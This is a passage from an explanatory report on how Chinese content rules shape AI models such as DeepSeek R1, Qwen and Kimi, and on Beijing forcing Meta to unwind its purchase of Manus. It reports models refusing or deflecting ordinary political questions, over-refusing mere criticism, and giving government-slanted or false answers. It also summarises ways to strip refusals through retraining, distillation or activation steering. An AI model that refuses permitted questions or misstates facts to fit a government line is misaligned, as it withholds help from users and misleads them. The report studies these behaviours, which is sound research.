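*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that the political restrictions in DeepSeek's R1, a model released in January 2025, remained when people ran it privately. The researchers collected about 10,000 English questions that R1 censored and three other models did not treat as harmful. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but for 97% of these questions it skipped that step and gave a standard answer favourable to the Chinese government. It refused to answer the rest. Because the researchers kept only the questions that R1 censored, their collection shows what the censorship looks like but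 not how common it is.

Other developers can remove much of this behaviour. Perplexity, an American search company, published a retrained version of R1 in February 2025 that answers questions the original avoided. Full retraining may not be necessary. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes a way to reduce refusals by adjusting a model's internal calculations while it runs. In one test, a version of Qwen refused to answer a question about what young Chinese people think of their political system, but gave a balanced answer after the adjustment.

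A model distilled from a Chinese one may also lack its restrictions. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a new model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of questions. DeepSeek's model said there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model said the evidence showed that the state had held them in "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the new one lacked the censorship. It also sells distilled models, though it says none come from Chinese ones.

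Most users will not retrain a Chinese model, and Just Security warns that one running entirely on American hardware can still present Beijing's territorial claims as settled fact. Developers abroad can also pass on restrictions without noticing, and Pan and Xu mention concerns about GeoGPT, a tool for geologists built on Qwen. The choice of host may matter too. CEIAS accessed its four models through OpenRouter, which sends requests to various companies' servers, and some of those companies may add their own instructions.

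### Law, training data and company caution

These studies show that Chinese models behave differently, but the 2023 measures are only one possible reason. Chinese companies also train their models on more Chinese text, from an internet that officials have censored for decades. A model can repeat the government's position because its training data contained little else on the subject.

Training data has some effect, because models from companies that the measures do not bind also answer differently depending on the language. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports research showing that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Training data could therefore explain part of the difference between languages in the Kimi and DeepSeek results.

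Limited data or weaker technology explains the refusals less well. Pan and Xu's 145 questions included 30 on subjects that Chinese media discuss openly, and the Chinese and non-Chinese models differed much less on these. If either explanation were the main one, the gap should have remained. The timing also suggests that the law played a part. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in their study released before August 2023, refused far less often than the three later ones. However, that is a single model, and its academic origins might also explain the difference. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals.

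Officials have also pressed companies directly. During a campaign against AI misuse from April to July 2025, the regulator reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. Regulation may therefore account for part of the effect of training data.

Company caution probably makes the restrictions broader than the government needs. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often allowed criticism but removed posts that could help people organise. The Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' experiment refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When asked to classify such requests, three of the four models usually distinguished criticism from organising, and correctly classified 95% of the criticism. Companies have a reason to refuse too much,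 because a forbidden answer risks a penalty while an unnecessary refusal mostly annoys a customer, unless the company exceeds the limit on wrong refusals.

The evidence suggests that the law is the main cause of the refusals, while training data contributes more to the slant of the answers. It is harder to tell whether the companies' location or their market matters because, like the Californian developers, they have many customers where they are based. A Chinese company that served only foreign customers would provide a better test, especially if it trained its models in China.

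### Why companies publish one model

A Chinese developer could avoid the problem by making one version for China and another for everyone else. The political training comes late in development, after the expensive part, so a second version should cost little compared with the whole model. Outsiders have removed restrictions easily, which suggests the same. By Siegmann and Anderljung's reasoning about European rules, a company can confine this kind of change to one market.

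But the benefits of a second version are also small, since many foreign customers want help with programming or mathematics and rarely ask about Tiananmen Square. Each extra version needs its own testing and maintenance, and a company may lose sales if the two perform differently. These costs could be enough to make companies offer the same version everywhere (non-divisibility).

Developers based in China have a further reason to apply its content rules to models they release abroad. A company can geofence a chatbot, but not a model file that people have already downloaded. Users in China could obtain the foreign version, and the Chinese authorities could still reach the company's managers and staff. The 2023 exemption might not reassure them, because other Chinese laws on political speech would still apply. An American company that published the same file would face much less risk. None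 of the studies measures how much fear of punishment influences developers, but it is the most plausible way that being based in China, rather than selling there, affects the models.

China's content rules can therefore change a product in countries they do not cover. Ring could switch a feature off by address, so the Illinois law did not affect its customers in Seattle. DeepSeek, by contrast, published R1 as a single set of weights, so users in Seattle got the same restrictions as users in Shanghai. The effect is weaker than a legal duty because anyone with enough skill can alter their copy of the model. It is also uneven, as the English answers from GLM and the earlier Kimi show.

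### Manus moves to Singapore

A Chinese developer could try to escape its home government's influence by leaving China. The best-documented recent attempt to leave is by Butterfly Effect, the developer of Manus, although the content rules were not its reason. Manus is an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports on its own. Butterfly Effect started in 2022, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, and launched Manus in March 2025.

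Two months later it raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. It then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and reincorporated in Singapore. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), this allowed it to get around US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies. The reported reason for leaving China was therefore an American rule that applied to the company because it was based there.

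The move worked at first. Manus reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue within eight months of its launch, and on 29 December 2025 Meta bought it for more than $2 billion. Manus was a Singaporean company by then, and the sale gave it a Californian owner.

### Beijing cancels the sale

China's commerce ministry began to examine Meta's acquisition of Manus in January 2026. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's top economic planning agency, ordered the companies to undo the deal (China Money Network, *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition*, 2026). The commission issued the order on national security grounds (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026).

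Meta complied, although it is based in California. The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reports that Meta barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems from the start of June. In August, Manus announced that it would operate independently again and delete some users' data from the period since the sale.

China had influence over both Manus and Meta. Manus had Chinese investors, including Tencent, and its founders had built the business in China. Meta's main apps are not available in China, but Chinese advertisers use them to reach customers abroad and provided about a tenth of Meta's revenue in 2024. Beijing's claim over Manus therefore came from the company's origins, while its power over Meta may have come partly from trade.

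Singapore did not try to protect Manus, which had moved there. In July its national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, said that China's order had not violated local law. China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026) reports Chee's view that the home country's government, not Singapore, decides whether a technology company may leave. American states have no comparable power over companies that move to another state, so Colorado could not have stopped Palantir from going to Florida or cancelled a later sale.

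Beijing did not publicly stop Manus from moving in 2025, and intervened only after an American company had bought it. The order concerned who owned Manus, not what the agent could say or do. The case is therefore strong evidence that a national government can still control a company's sale after the company has left, but weak evidence that its content rules would follow the company abroad.

The cancelled sale brought Manus closer to China again. In June its early investors were planning to buy it back for $2 billion, and it was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China (The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026)). On 8 October Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million (S$639 million) in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, with Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund taking part (AsiaOne's *Manus raises more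 than $639m after Meta exit* (2026)). The company planned to hire in China as well as abroad. *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026) describes its attempt to find opportunities outside China as a failure, though it had reportedly sought a valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta had agreed to pay.

Other founders will find it harder to follow the same route. On 1 July 2026 China brought in new rules on overseas investment, which Cheng (2026), in *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block*, links to the Manus ban. The rules give the authorities a broad legal basis for influencing how money and staff move across the border (CNA, *China imposes 'national security' rules on overseas investments*, 2026). Beijing could use them to intervene when a company tries to leave, before any foreign buyer appears.
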